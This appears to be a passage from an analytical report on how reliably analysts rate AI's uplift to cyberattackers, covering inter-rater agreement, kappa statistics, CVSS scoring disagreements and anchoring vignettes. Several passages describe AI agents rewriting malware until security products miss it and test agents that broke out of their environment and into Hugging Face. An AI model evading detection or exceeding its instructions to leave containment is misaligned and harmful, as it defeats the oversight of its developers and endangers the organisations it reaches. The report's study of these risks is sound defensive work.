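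AI may make a bigger difference to weaker groups. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that less experienced groups could potentially run attacks like GTG-1002's. Its 2026 report describes a politically motivated hacker and several financially motivated individuals who kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but it is the investigators' opinion about what would have happened without AI, since case studies can only document the harm that attackers did with it.

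In principle, an extra column would fix this omission. An analyst could rate each stage twice, once for the attacker with ordinary tools and once for the attacker with AI, and readers could see the difference. The first rating is hard to produce. Experiments like RAND's can produce it for volunteers, some of whom work without a chatbot, but investigators can't rerun GTG-1002 without Claude.

### Defenders

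Defenders also use AI. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002, and Google has used AI to find a flaw in the widely used SQLite database software before the faulty version came out. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the Google example but argues that most organisations can't do anything similar. These "trailing-edge" organisations, as the paper calls them, run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. The paper cites a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

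Neglecting security could be a reasonable gamble while attacks depended on scarce human labour. Suppose a gang expects a 2% chance of getting £50,000 out of the pump maker, which makes an attempt worth £1,000. If an attempt costs £3,000 in skilled labour, the gang won't bother. If an agent cuts the cost to £200, the gang will, even though the pump maker's network and the chance of success haven't changed. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, likewise argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that agents make it worthwhile to search the forgotten websites and old software of organisations that no skilled attacker would previously have looked at.

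Murphy and Stone also draw on earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which suggests that when attackers and defenders both invest more, either can benefit. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both sides invest little, the attacker will probably find one. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough may find them all first. If AI works like extra investment on both sides, the same model could help Google's defenders more than its attackers, but help the pump maker's attackers more than its defenders.

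This is why a "help to defenders" column wouldn't be much use in a table for a whole country, where it would average over organisations with opposite answers. The column makes more sense in a table that one organisation draws up for itself, because many defences apply to particular stages of an attack. For example, CISA recommends segmenting networks, which limits lateral movement, and strengthening authentication, which makes stolen passwords less useful.

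Response time is harder to assign to a stage. Roth notes that an alert may arrive within seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. An hour is fast enough for the 13-hour attack on the pump maker but too slow for an intruder who steals the data within minutes. The organisation has to compare its response time with how long the whole attack takes.

Attackers respond to defences too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. A rating of evasion based on the first version would be out of date as soon as the agents replaced it. But Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects agents' haste to lead them into decoy systems, which would let defenders exploit the attackers' speed.

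### Observed use and available capability

Guru and colleagues' 6.5% figure for lateral movement is based on what banned users asked Claude to do up to March 2026. A month later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could take over AISI's entire simulated network. In its September report, which covers cases up to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models or on Claude Fable, another of its most capable models. All the cyberattacks in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

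Anthropic says that its safeguards greatly reduce what attackers can do with the stronger models. Other possible explanations for the gap are that attackers had little access to these models, found cheaper ones good enough, or escaped notice. If safeguards are holding attackers back, the gap could close quickly once someone releases an equally capable model that people can run on their own computers. If cheaper models are good enough for most crime, the gap could last for years.

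Google's report and OpenAI's tests show a similar gap between real attacks and what models can do. The frameworks that Google's analysts saw in real attacks exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities", while GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser in OpenAI's tests. Google nevertheless expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, a change that can't be predicted by counting past cases.

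Two columns would largely solve this problem, one for what attackers have done at each stage and one for what the best available models can do in tests. For lateral movement, the columns would show rare use but high capability, which is a good reason to prepare for AI-assisted attacks at that stage. The analyst would need to date both columns and name the models, because a year of observed use may mostly reflect models that attackers no longer choose.

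### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were ones that OpenAI was testing, with no state or criminal group behind them.

The NCSC's table has columns only for human attackers, so it doesn't cover autonomous AI agents. Adding a column for them wouldn't help much, because the table rates uplift, which is how much AI improves an attacker's capabilities, and without the AI there would be no attacker to compare against.

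ATT&CK depends less on the attacker being human. MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 attributes each technique to "the adversary", usually using Claude Code. An analyst could write "the agent" instead and still use the catalogue to record how the agents got into Hugging Face. Defenders would also do much the same work at each stage, since a stolen password gives an agent the same access as a human spy.

Anthropic's score addresses part of the problem. Guru and colleagues add up its parts, so a case that earns no points for the attacker can still score up to 65. Their example of a case without clear intent is an inexperienced user who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce a self-spreading exploit. But Anthropic scores customers' accounts and usually responds to misuse by banning the account, which doesn't help when the developer is running the test.

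OpenAI's levels fit the breach better because they rate the model and because a Critical rating requires safeguards during development, when the breach happened. But the levels measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to do something nobody asked for. Two models with the same hacking skill could differ greatly in how often they leave their test environment.

To assess the risk of another such breach, an analyst would have to estimate how often agents exceed their instructions, how well the test environment contains them, and how much damage they could do outside it. Stage ratings help only with the third estimate. The first two concern the agents' behaviour and the developer's precautions before any attack begins, so they require a different kind of assessment.

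## Do different raters reach the same rating?

Suppose the pump maker hires two analysts to rate how much AI would help an attacker at each stage. For lateral movement, one writes "minimal" and the other writes "significant". The company can't tell which to believe, and if it had hired only one analyst, it wouldn't have known there was a problem.

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same case the same rating. A rater can also be inconsistent over time, rating the same case differently months later with no new information. Agreement does not show that ratings are accurate, because raters who agree can all be wrong.

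In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the industry's standard way to score how severe a flaw is. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users what its "availability" question covers. According to the manual, it covers whether the affected software keeps running properly, and 74 people (38%) chose that answer. But 112 people (57%) thought it also covers access to data. Two users picked at random would both choose this wrong answer about 33% of the time and both choose the right one about 14% of the time.

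Nobody knows the correct ratings for how much AI helps attackers. Experiments like RAND's come closest to providing them, but they cover few tasks and soon go out of date. Agreement between raters is much easier to measure than accuracy because it only takes a second rater.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two analysts each fill in a table with five stages and four classes of attacker. They choose the same level in 12 of the 20 cells, or 60%. Some of those matches would have happened by luck. One analyst wrote "minimal" in 10 cells, "moderate" in 6 and "significant" in 4, and the other wrote them in 12, 4 and 4. If both had scattered their ratings at random, they would both have written "minimal" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cells, "moderate" in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% and "significant" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. That makes 40% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for it:

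κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the analysts achieved a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

This version of kappa treats a disagreement between "minimal" and "moderate" the same as one between "minimal" and "significant". That makes sense for a nominal scale, but on an ordinal scale the second disagreement is worse. Weighted kappa accounts for the size of each gap. If neighbouring levels are one step apart, random ratings in this example would differ by an average of 0.82 steps per cell. If all eight disagreements are one step, the actual average is 8/20 = 0.40, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.40/0.82 = 0.51. If six of the eight are two steps and the other two are one step, the average is 0.70 and weighted kappa falls to 0.15. Unweighted kappa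 is 0.33 in both cases.

Setting the weights by counting the steps between ratings treats every step as equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. An analyst who thinks "significant" is far above "moderate" would choose different weights and get a different result.

Kappa can also be very low when raters agree about nearly everything. Suppose both analysts rate 19 of the 20 cells "minimal" and one "moderate", but choose different cells for "moderate". They agree on 90% of cells, but chance would give 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, reports a kappa of about 0 for one field because nearly every record fell into the same category. A table with mostly "minimal" ratings would have the same problem, so it's worth publishing the raw percentage agreement next to kappa.

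### Published agreement on AI-assisted attacks

The NCSC didn't report how many analysts produced the ratings in its table or how much their opinions differed. The "minimal uplift" rating for lateral movement may have been unanimous or a compromise between analysts who wanted "no uplift" and analysts who wanted "moderate".

Guru and colleagues don't report how many investigators scored each banned account, or whether a second investigator would have given the same score. Their rank correlation of 0.96 tests only the formula, and could be just as high if every investigator defined a serious impact differently.

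The organisers of the University College London workshop published the interquartile range of the groups' ratings (the width of the middle half), but had too little data to analyse in detail how the groups differed. Each group placed its crimes jointly, so no one recorded any disagreement within a group.

The survey by Mirsky and colleagues is more informative because its 35 experts answered separately. The researchers give standard deviations instead of an agreement coefficient, but these can be roughly converted into one. Finn's coefficient compares the variance of the ratings with the variance of random answers:

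Finn's coefficient = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answers)

On a seven-point scale, random answers have a variance of 4. The standard deviations for the 14 attack stages range from roughly 1.2 to 1.8, so the coefficient ranges from about 1 − 1.44/4 = 0.64 down to 1 − 3.24/4 = 0.19. For the most disputed stages, the experts' answers varied nearly as much as random answers would.

The averages are steadier than the individual answers. With 35 experts, the standard error is at most about 0.3 points, while the stage averages span up to 2.5 points. The averages are therefore precise enough to separate the highest-rated stages from the lowest-rated, but stages a few tenths of a point apart might well rank in a different order with a different panel.

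Rodriguez and colleagues had ten of Google's offensive security experts estimate what it would take to repeat 13 historical attacks without AI. Two experts reviewed each of seven attacks, but only one reviewed each of the other six, so those six have no second opinion to compare. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does analyse the spread among its experts, and warns that all of them "might be far from the true value".

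Raters sometimes appear to disagree only because some of them misunderstood the question. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop on how much AI helps with cyberattacks. The researchers dropped two experts' answers after discussions confirmed that those experts had misread the question. Without those discussions, the answers would have looked like real disagreement.

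Studies of attacks on AI systems do publish kappas. For *Agents of Chaos*, two people independently extracted attacks from the literature and classified them. They agreed on the class of attack 79% of the time (κ = 0.75), but agreed only 41% of the time on which part of the system a safeguard applied to (κ = 0.37). These figures cover only the attacks that both people recorded, out of 280 found by one and 251 by the other. The categories are also nominal, so the result is more relevant to sorting an intrusion into ATT&CK techniques than to rating AI's help as "minimal" or "moderate". Still, it suggests that a high kappa for one variable doesn't guarantee a high kappa for another.

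*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares how about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks with how often those risks appeared in 6,639 recorded incidents. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of the most important software security risks. Kappa between the rankings by score and by frequency was about 0.20, and its 90% interval included zero. This comparison is closer to a test of accuracy than of agreement between raters, but it is an imperfect test because the practitioners were judging importance and the databases contain only incidents that somebody made public. Most of the 20 risks are also flaws in AI products, so the low kappa doesn't show that experts are wrong about attackers who use AI.

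### Language models as raters

Language models can rate thousands of cases in the time an expert needs for a few, and several researchers have tried using them for CVSS scoring. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had five families of models score more than 31,000 flaws. Their performance depended on the model and on which part of the score they were assigning.

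The models' errors also tend to go in the same direction. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 reports of software flaws whose severity scores the software's makers had confirmed. The models overestimated severity far more often than they underestimated it, and almost never recognised a low-severity flaw. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction on a different task. Five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated an organisation's security risks 1.66 points lower on average than human experts did.

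Eight models that share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong, and adding a ninth won't help. Lambros and Wilson had three models sort their incidents, then checked the results by hand. For some categories 93% of the assignments were right, but for attacks on the databases that AI systems use to look things up, only 13% were, mostly because the models confused that category with neighbouring ones.

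A close match with published CVSS scores doesn't prove that a model has good judgement. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of 23 studies, concludes that high accuracy mostly shows that a model can learn how the scores are built. None of the studies directly compared models with human analysts' decisions in a controlled test. Models also have no large set of accepted scores to learn from when rating how much AI helps attackers. Anthropic could have Claude grade the technical sophistication of the same accounts twice to check its consistency, but human investigators would still need to check whether the grades are any good.

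### Disagreement in CVSS scores

CVSS is the best place to look for evidence because it is widely used and has a manual. Raters answer eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Different raters are supposed to give the same flaw the same score, but *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) describes a flaw that scores 8.8 (high) in one well-known database and 5.5 (medium) in another.

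Wunder and colleagues had each of their 196 participants score four flaws. They concentrated on three questions that experienced users had found troublesome. Some of their results:

| Flaw and question | Most common answer | Official answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaw: network or local attack? | Network (about 70%) | Network | 0.33 |
| Acrobat flaw: network or local attack? | Local (about 60%) | Local | 0.21 |
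| Malicious code in a link: must the victim do something? | Yes (76%) | Yes | 0.25 |
| Malicious code stored on a website: must the victim do something? | Yes (58%) | Yes | 0.02 |
| The same flaw: does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | No (about 60%) | Yes | 0.04 |

Most participants gave the wrong answer in the last row, which covers the question CVSS calls "scope". About 60% answered "no" for every flaw where the researchers examined scope, whether or not that was correct. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to tossing a coin ten times.

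Measured agreement also depends heavily on the choice of statistic. For a flaw in a banking app, about 60% of participants chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent", meaning that the attacker has to be on a nearby network. The split is similar to the one for Acrobat, but Finn's coefficient is 0.75 instead of 0.21. The coefficient is higher because it gives less weight to disagreements between closer levels, and "adjacent" is one level away from "network" while "local" is two.

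Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity (none, low, medium, high or critical) of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down. This looks more like noise than the result of people learning something or becoming more worried about security in general, since either would probably have moved most of the ratings in the same direction.

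Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how many answers participants got right. Neither did official training courses, though only about a dozen participants had taken one. By contrast, an earlier experiment by Allodi and colleagues, with 73 students and professionals, found that experience improves accuracy. In another experiment, by Holm and Afridi, 384 people used an older version of CVSS, and 38% of their ratings put a flaw in a different severity class from the US government's database.

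These percentages don't transfer directly to AI ratings. Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked troublesome questions, which makes CVSS look worse than it usually is. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas an assessment at work involves ten people on average. But the researchers avoided the questions that depend most on context, such as how much confidential data a flaw exposes. Ratings of AI's help depend almost entirely on context, because that help varies with the attacker, the victim's network and the model. CVSS users also had a manual, worked examples and a choice of two to four answers per question. The NCSC's levels have no definitions, so analysts working separately are unlikely to agree on them more often than CVSS users did.

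Some participants also decided on a score first and then chose ratings that would produce it. One thought a flaw deserved a low score and got it by claiming that the attacker needed physical access to the machine. Any score made of several parts allows this, including Anthropic's. An investigator who is already sure that an account is dangerous can rate the parts so that the total is high.

### DREAD and probability words

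Microsoft had a similar experience with DREAD, a simpler scheme in which its engineers rated threats to their software on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, usually from 1 to 10, and averaged the results. Microsoft had dropped the method by 2008 because the ratings were inconsistent and open to endless argument. This was a company's experience, not an experiment, so there is no kappa. But DREAD resembles many AI threat ratings more closely than CVSS does, since raters choose a number on a long scale with little to distinguish a 6 from a 7. Researchers still use DREAD. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used language models to score 56 attacks on AI models with DREAD and three other schemes, because scoring them all by hand would have taken too much expert time.

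Readers can also disagree about what a rating means after raters agree on it. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Even when readers had the panel's table of definitions, they differed widely in the probabilities they assigned to such words, and their estimates were on average closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range next to the word in each sentence helped. A later study in 24 countries found much the same pattern.

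Like the panel's table, the NCSC's probability yardstick appears once, near the start of the assessment, and the sentences contain only the words. Budescu's participants were members of the public, so security professionals may do better, but "realistic possibility" is a less familiar phrase than "very likely". The NCSC could easily fix this by printing the range beside each phrase, such as "40% to just under 50%" beside "realistic possibility". It can't do the same for "moderate uplift" until it decides what range that covers.

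### Written criteria

A definition has to give an amount, an attacker and a baseline. For lateral movement, for example, "minimal" could mean that AI cuts the time a novice needs to reach a second machine by less than 10%, compared with the same novice using ordinary tools. The 10% figure is invented, and an analyst may have no good way to estimate the time saved. But two analysts using this definition would be estimating the same quantity, even if they disagreed about its size.

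AI companies often don't specify how much a model must help an attacker to cross a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that sets its threshold for cyberattacks at "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker. The company proposes to measure uplift in controlled trials, which is a good idea, but doesn't define how much counts as material. Two reviewers could accept the same trial result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

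The evidence that written criteria help is decent but not strong. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, people who used the CVSS documents while scoring did about 0.4 standard deviations better, but they may simply have been more careful people. About 30% of respondents had never read the documents, and the guidance on difficult cases is spread over several of them, so it would make sense to print the criteria on the rating form. Better wording can't fix every question, though. CVSS defined "Scope" and gave examples, but dropped it in version 4.0.

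Splitting a vague question into several specific ones may also help. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* reports that models' scores agree better with published scores when the models score each part of CVSS separately than when they give a single number. An analyst rating AI's help with phishing could separately estimate the time saved and the change in success rate.

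### Worked reference cases

Raters can learn from reference cases what counts as "moderate". An organisation could have its analysts rate GTG-1002 and a few well-documented intrusions before they rate new ones.

Raters have to work through such cases and discuss their mistakes, because publishing the cases isn't enough. The survey by Wunder and colleagues took its Chrome and Acrobat flaws from the official CVSS examples, which give the correct answers, yet 30% to 40% of participants chose a different answer.

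There is some evidence that raters agree more after calibrating their standards. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how well models understand the malicious text used in attacks on websites, had experts give scores for accuracy, completeness and sensitivity. Their weighted kappas for the total score rose from between 0.22 and 0.41 before calibration to between 0.93 and 0.97 after it. Some of that improvement may only mean that the experts had settled their differences over these particular items. On a separate validation set, agreement after calibration was 0.72 and 0.74 in two batches, measured with a related statistic (the intraclass correlation), and 0.59 when a further expert checked the scores. Those figures are probably a better guide to how a trained team would do on new cases.

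### Independent rating before discussion

Analysts who discuss a case before rating it tend to adopt the opinion of whoever spoke early or has the highest rank. If each analyst writes down a rating before the discussion, they can still change their minds, but the organisation keeps a record of their independent ratings.

It matters whether agreement is measured before or after raters discuss their ratings, because agreement after a discussion is nearly guaranteed. Wunder and colleagues had two researchers sort participants' comments into 21 categories. Working separately, the researchers reached a kappa above 0.75 for 11 of the categories. They then discussed their disagreements and resolved them all. Only the result from before the discussion gives any idea of whether another pair of researchers would have sorted the comments the same way.

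The same precaution works with AI raters. Lambros and Wilson's reviewer classified each of 1,200 incidents from its text alone, then saw the three models' votes and made a final decision. An Anthropic investigator could likewise score an account before seeing Claude's grade. If two investigators both scored the same random sample of 100 accounts, Anthropic could calculate a rough kappa and publish it without revealing anything about the accounts.

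### Publishing the spread

The easiest remedy is to report how many analysts chose each rating, which doesn't require any change to how they rate. If nine analysts rated lateral movement, the cell could read "minimal (5), moderate (3), significant (1)" instead of "minimal". A defender with a lot to lose might want to hear from the analyst who wrote "significant", who may have seen a model do something the others hadn't. The NCSC could publish these counts without disclosing any of its classified evidence.

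Ratings can have a narrow spread and still be wrong, since the analysts may all rely on the same reports. In early 2024, for example, nine analysts who had watched the same chatbots fail at the same tasks could easily have all judged that AI was little help with lateral movement. Their ratings would have had zero spread but would have been out of date by April 2026.

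## Does the same rating mean the same thing at different stages?

Even if all nine analysts agree that AI gives "significant" help with both phishing and writing exploits, a defender comparing the two stages still needs to know whether "significant" means the same amount of help in each.

A hypothetical attacker needs 2 hours to research a target and write a phishing email, and 40 hours to write a working exploit. AI cuts the phishing task to 10 minutes and the exploit task to 20 hours. This makes phishing 12 times as fast and exploit writing only twice as fast, but it saves 20 hours on the exploit and less than 2 on the email. An analyst who compares ratios would rate phishing higher, while one who compares hours saved would rate the exploit higher. Neither has made a mistake, because a rating of "significant" doesn't specify a ratio or a difference.

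The answer also depends on how often the attacker repeats each task. If the attacker writes to 50 people separately but needs only one exploit, AI saves nearly 92 hours on phishing and 20 on the exploit. AI saves more time on phishing than on the exploit if the attacker writes at least 11 emails.

### Baselines and ceilings

The NCSC added "from low base" to the novices' ratings for social engineering and tools, but readers can't tell from the phrase how to compare such a gain with one from a higher base. It's also unclear why only those two ratings have it. It can't simply mark the stages where novices gain more than organised criminals, because they also gain more in reconnaissance, where the NCSC left it out. The novices' rating for exfiltration is "uplift" without the phrase, although they presumably don't start out good at that either.

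A low baseline makes ratios look large and differences look small. With AI, the group attacking the pump maker fooled four times as many recipients, a gain of six percentage points. Suppose AI also raises the group's chance of writing a working exploit from 0.1% to 1%. The ratio is larger (ten), but the difference is smaller (0.9 percentage points). If the group had no chance without AI, the ratio is undefined. This affects comparisons between stages because almost anybody can send an email, but few people can write an exploit.

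Other attackers already succeed so often that AI can't add much. Suppose a state group sends a document to 50 employees of one company and needs only one of them to open it. If each employee has a 10% chance of being fooled, independently of the others, the group's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If AI doubles the success rate of each message to 20%, the chance of getting in rises only to 99.999%.

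A rating of "minimal" can mean that AI is bad at the work or that attackers hardly need the help. If AI was bad at the work, better models can quickly make the rating out of date, as they did for lateral movement in 2026. Better models matter much less if attackers could already do the work about as well as it can be done. Readers who see only the word "minimal" can't tell which ratings to recheck when a new model comes out.

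### Different measures of success

A phishing attempt might count as successful if the target replies or opens a document, an exploit if the code works, and evasion if no alarm goes off. Rodriguez and colleagues list several ways to measure how much easier AI makes a stage for an attacker: the time the task takes, how often the AI succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the task against many targets. Each measure is reasonable, but if an analyst rates exploits by success rate and phishing by the number of targets, the same rating means different things at the two stages.

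Scoring every stage as a percentage doesn't necessarily make the ratings comparable. In the tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash by Rodriguez and colleagues, the model succeeded 40% of the time at operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% at developing malware, 11.11% at gathering information and 6.25% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers don't show that the challenges in each group were equally hard, so these rates don't establish that the model was six times better at hiding than at exploiting. The researchers suggest that it did well at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax, so the 40% may reflect the type of challenge more than an ability to hide from real defenders.

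The percentages also seem to come from very few challenges. One success in nine is 11.11%, and one in sixteen is 6.25%. If those were the actual counts, one more success at exploitation would have raised its score to 12.5%, above the score for information gathering.

### Unequal breadth and evidence

The NCSC's row for "social engineering, phishing, passwords" covers at least three kinds of work, while lateral movement has a row to itself. ATT&CK's stages also vary in breadth. In one edition, lateral movement had 9 techniques and defense evasion had 47. If analysts rate a stage by the best thing AI can do there, broader stages will tend to get higher ratings. For example, if each technique had an independent 5% chance of being one where AI is very useful, lateral movement would have a 37% chance of containing at least one such technique, and defense evasion would have a 91% chance.

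Rating the average technique would remove this bias, but then one excellent use of AI could have little effect on the rating if AI does nothing for 46 other techniques. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so the average may be the less useful rating. Analysts should at least state which rating they mean.

The evidence is also better for some stages than others. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on two main kinds of Google data: what known hacking groups asked Gemini to do, and findings from investigations of real breaches by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The Gemini records can show that somebody researched a target even if no attack followed. Mandiant's investigators can reconstruct what an intruder did inside a network, but they may not be able to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the commands.

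This could make AI look more useful early in an attack than later. The researchers' list of observed AI uses has seven examples for reconnaissance and only three for the kill chain's last stage, even though that stage covers eight ATT&CK stages. The examples are illustrative, not a count, and attackers may in fact have used Gemini less once they were inside. But an analyst who has seen little AI use at a stage because nobody could observe it should write "unknown" rather than "minimal".

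Coding agents have narrowed this gap because their developers can see many of the commands the agents run. This is why Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's lateral movement in some detail.

### Different experts for different stages

For their literature review, Mirsky and colleagues divided the ATT&CK stages among five academic teams by expertise, and the teams then checked one another's work. This is a good way to find relevant research, but it would be risky for producing ratings. A team that used "significant" generously would rate its stages higher than a stricter team would rate its own, and colleagues who checked the facts might not notice.

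In the survey, the same 35 experts rated all 14 stages, which avoided this problem. An expert who rates everything high raises the score of every stage, so the order of the stages stays the same. The disadvantage is that a specialist in phishing also has to rate privilege escalation.

Political scientists have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has more than 4,200 experts who rate countries on matters such as freedom from political killings. About five experts rate each country, and most experts rate only one country. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the problem as "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly'". If Mary and Bob rate different countries, a gap between their ratings could reflect a real difference between the countries or a difference in how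 Mary and Bob use the scale.

V-Dem therefore asks some experts, whom it calls bridge coders, to rate a second country over a long period. Their ratings show how strict the experts on one country are compared with the experts on another. A security organisation could likewise ask some of its phishing specialists to rate lateral movement. It might struggle to find enough who can rate both, since few V-Dem experts can rate more than a few countries and many are only comfortable rating their own.

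### Is a rough order good enough?

A supporter of cross-stage ratings could reply that experienced analysts think about how much AI helps the attacker's operation as a whole, not about ratios or hours. They write "significant" when it helps a lot, whatever the stage. The supporter could add that a company deciding what to fix first needs only a rough ranking.

Some evidence suggests that people can use a scale in similar ways without consulting each other. De la Cerda, Leslie and colleagues combined experts' placements of political parties on the economic left-right scale from Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States. The experts' use of the scale differed by a statistically significant but small amount. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures*, a study of ordinary citizens in nine European countries, also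 found relatively small differences when the researchers framed left and right in terms of policies and compared Western European countries.

Those conditions are favourable, because people have argued about left and right for generations and the researchers told the citizens what the scale was about. Analysts who rate AI's help, however, have no agreed definition of operational value, and they rate tasks as different as tricking a clerk and taking over a server.

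The defence works only if the analysts picture the same attacker with the same goal at every stage, because a good phishing email is worth more to a fraudster than to a spy who already has a password. They must also know each stage well enough to judge what the help is worth there. An organisation can test whether they use a common scale by asking them which kind of help the attacker would rather lose. If an analyst rates phishing "significant" and exploits "moderate", but thinks the attacker would rather lose the help with phishing, the ratings don't measure operational value.

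The gap between two stages' ratings also has to be larger than any difference in what the words mean at those stages. Suppose each rating in the NCSC's table could be one level too high or too low on a common scale. Two stages are then certain to be in the right order only if their ratings are at least three levels apart. Counting "no uplift" as the level below "minimal", only three comparisons pass this test, all in the novices' column, where lateral movement is rated below reconnaissance, social engineering and exfiltration.

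That is still useful to a small company whose main worry in 2024 was unskilled criminals. The company could reasonably have expected AI to improve the phishing emails it received before making intruders more skilled. A bank worried about organised crime could have learned much less from comparing the rows.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a method for correcting differences in how people use a scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out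 of office and nothing comparable had happened in China.

The respondents also rated five invented people who lacked clean drinking water and had different amounts of political influence. The least influential, Moses, couldn't vote, thought nobody in the government cared, and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than Moses's. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with that respondent's ratings of the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed. The Chinese respondents had been using a lower standard for what counted as having a say.

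These short descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same ones, so when two people rate a vignette differently, they are using the scale differently. Unlike the reference cases that organisations use to train raters, vignettes don't require anyone to learn the "right" rating.

In an invented example, two analysts use the NCSC's levels to rate AI's help with lateral movement in a new case, and each also rates three vignettes:

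| Case | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| A: a chatbot explains commands to the intruder | Moderate | No uplift |
| B: a chatbot suggests which machine to attack next | Uplift | Minimal |
| C: an agent moves through the network alone | Significant | Uplift |
| New case | Uplift | Moderate |
| Position of the new case | 4 (level with B) | 5 (between B and C) |

Three vignettes give seven possible positions, from 1 (below A) to 7 (above C). The first analyst chose the higher word for the new case, but the second placed it higher relative to the vignettes, so a reader who saw only the words would be wrong about which analyst rated the case higher.

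The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each analyst uses the words the same way for the vignettes as for the real case. An analyst who is calm about invented companies but alarmed by a break-in at a client would violate it. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all the analysts understand a vignette the same way. This would fail if one analyst imagined an early chatbot in case B and another imagined a current model, so the vignette should name the model, the attacker's skill and the kind of network.

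However, *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of quality of life, found that the two assumptions partly conflict. Participants need detail to understand a hypothetical patient in the same way, but the detail can make the patient seem so unlike them that they apply the scale differently. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, which used data on older people in eight countries in Africa and Asia, found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, add that vignettes take up respondents' time. Using three vignettes for each of ATT&CK's 15 stages would require 45 extra ratings from each analyst.

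Researchers can check the correction when they have an objective measurement. King and colleagues also asked people in China and Slovakia to rate their own eyesight and gave some of them an eye test. The Chinese respondents did considerably worse on the test, but a standard analysis of the self-ratings found no significant difference between the countries. After the correction with vignettes, the self-ratings also showed worse eyesight in China. An experiment that compares attackers with and without AI could provide an objective measurement for some stages.

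Even vignettes that work perfectly make analysts' ratings comparable only within a stage. King and colleagues give each question its own vignettes because one person may use different standards for different questions. An analyst may be strict about lateral movement and generous about phishing, so position 4 on one set of vignettes may not represent the same amount of help as position 4 on the other.

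V-Dem can use vignettes to compare countries because experts answer the same question about every country, and any expert can rate an imaginary one. Comparing attack stages this way would require every analyst to rate vignettes from all the stages on one clearly defined quantity, such as the labour AI saves a particular attacker. Without such a quantity, vignettes can correct for a team that rates strictly, but they can't show whether a 12-fold gain in phishing is larger than a 20-hour gain in exploits.

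### A common unit

Cost, time and probability of success are the obvious candidates for that quantity, but they can rank the stages differently. Suppose the attacker pays £20 an hour for writing phishing emails and £150 an hour for writing exploits. In the campaign with 50 emails and one exploit, AI saves more hours on phishing (92 against 20) but more money on the exploit (£3,000 against about £1,830).

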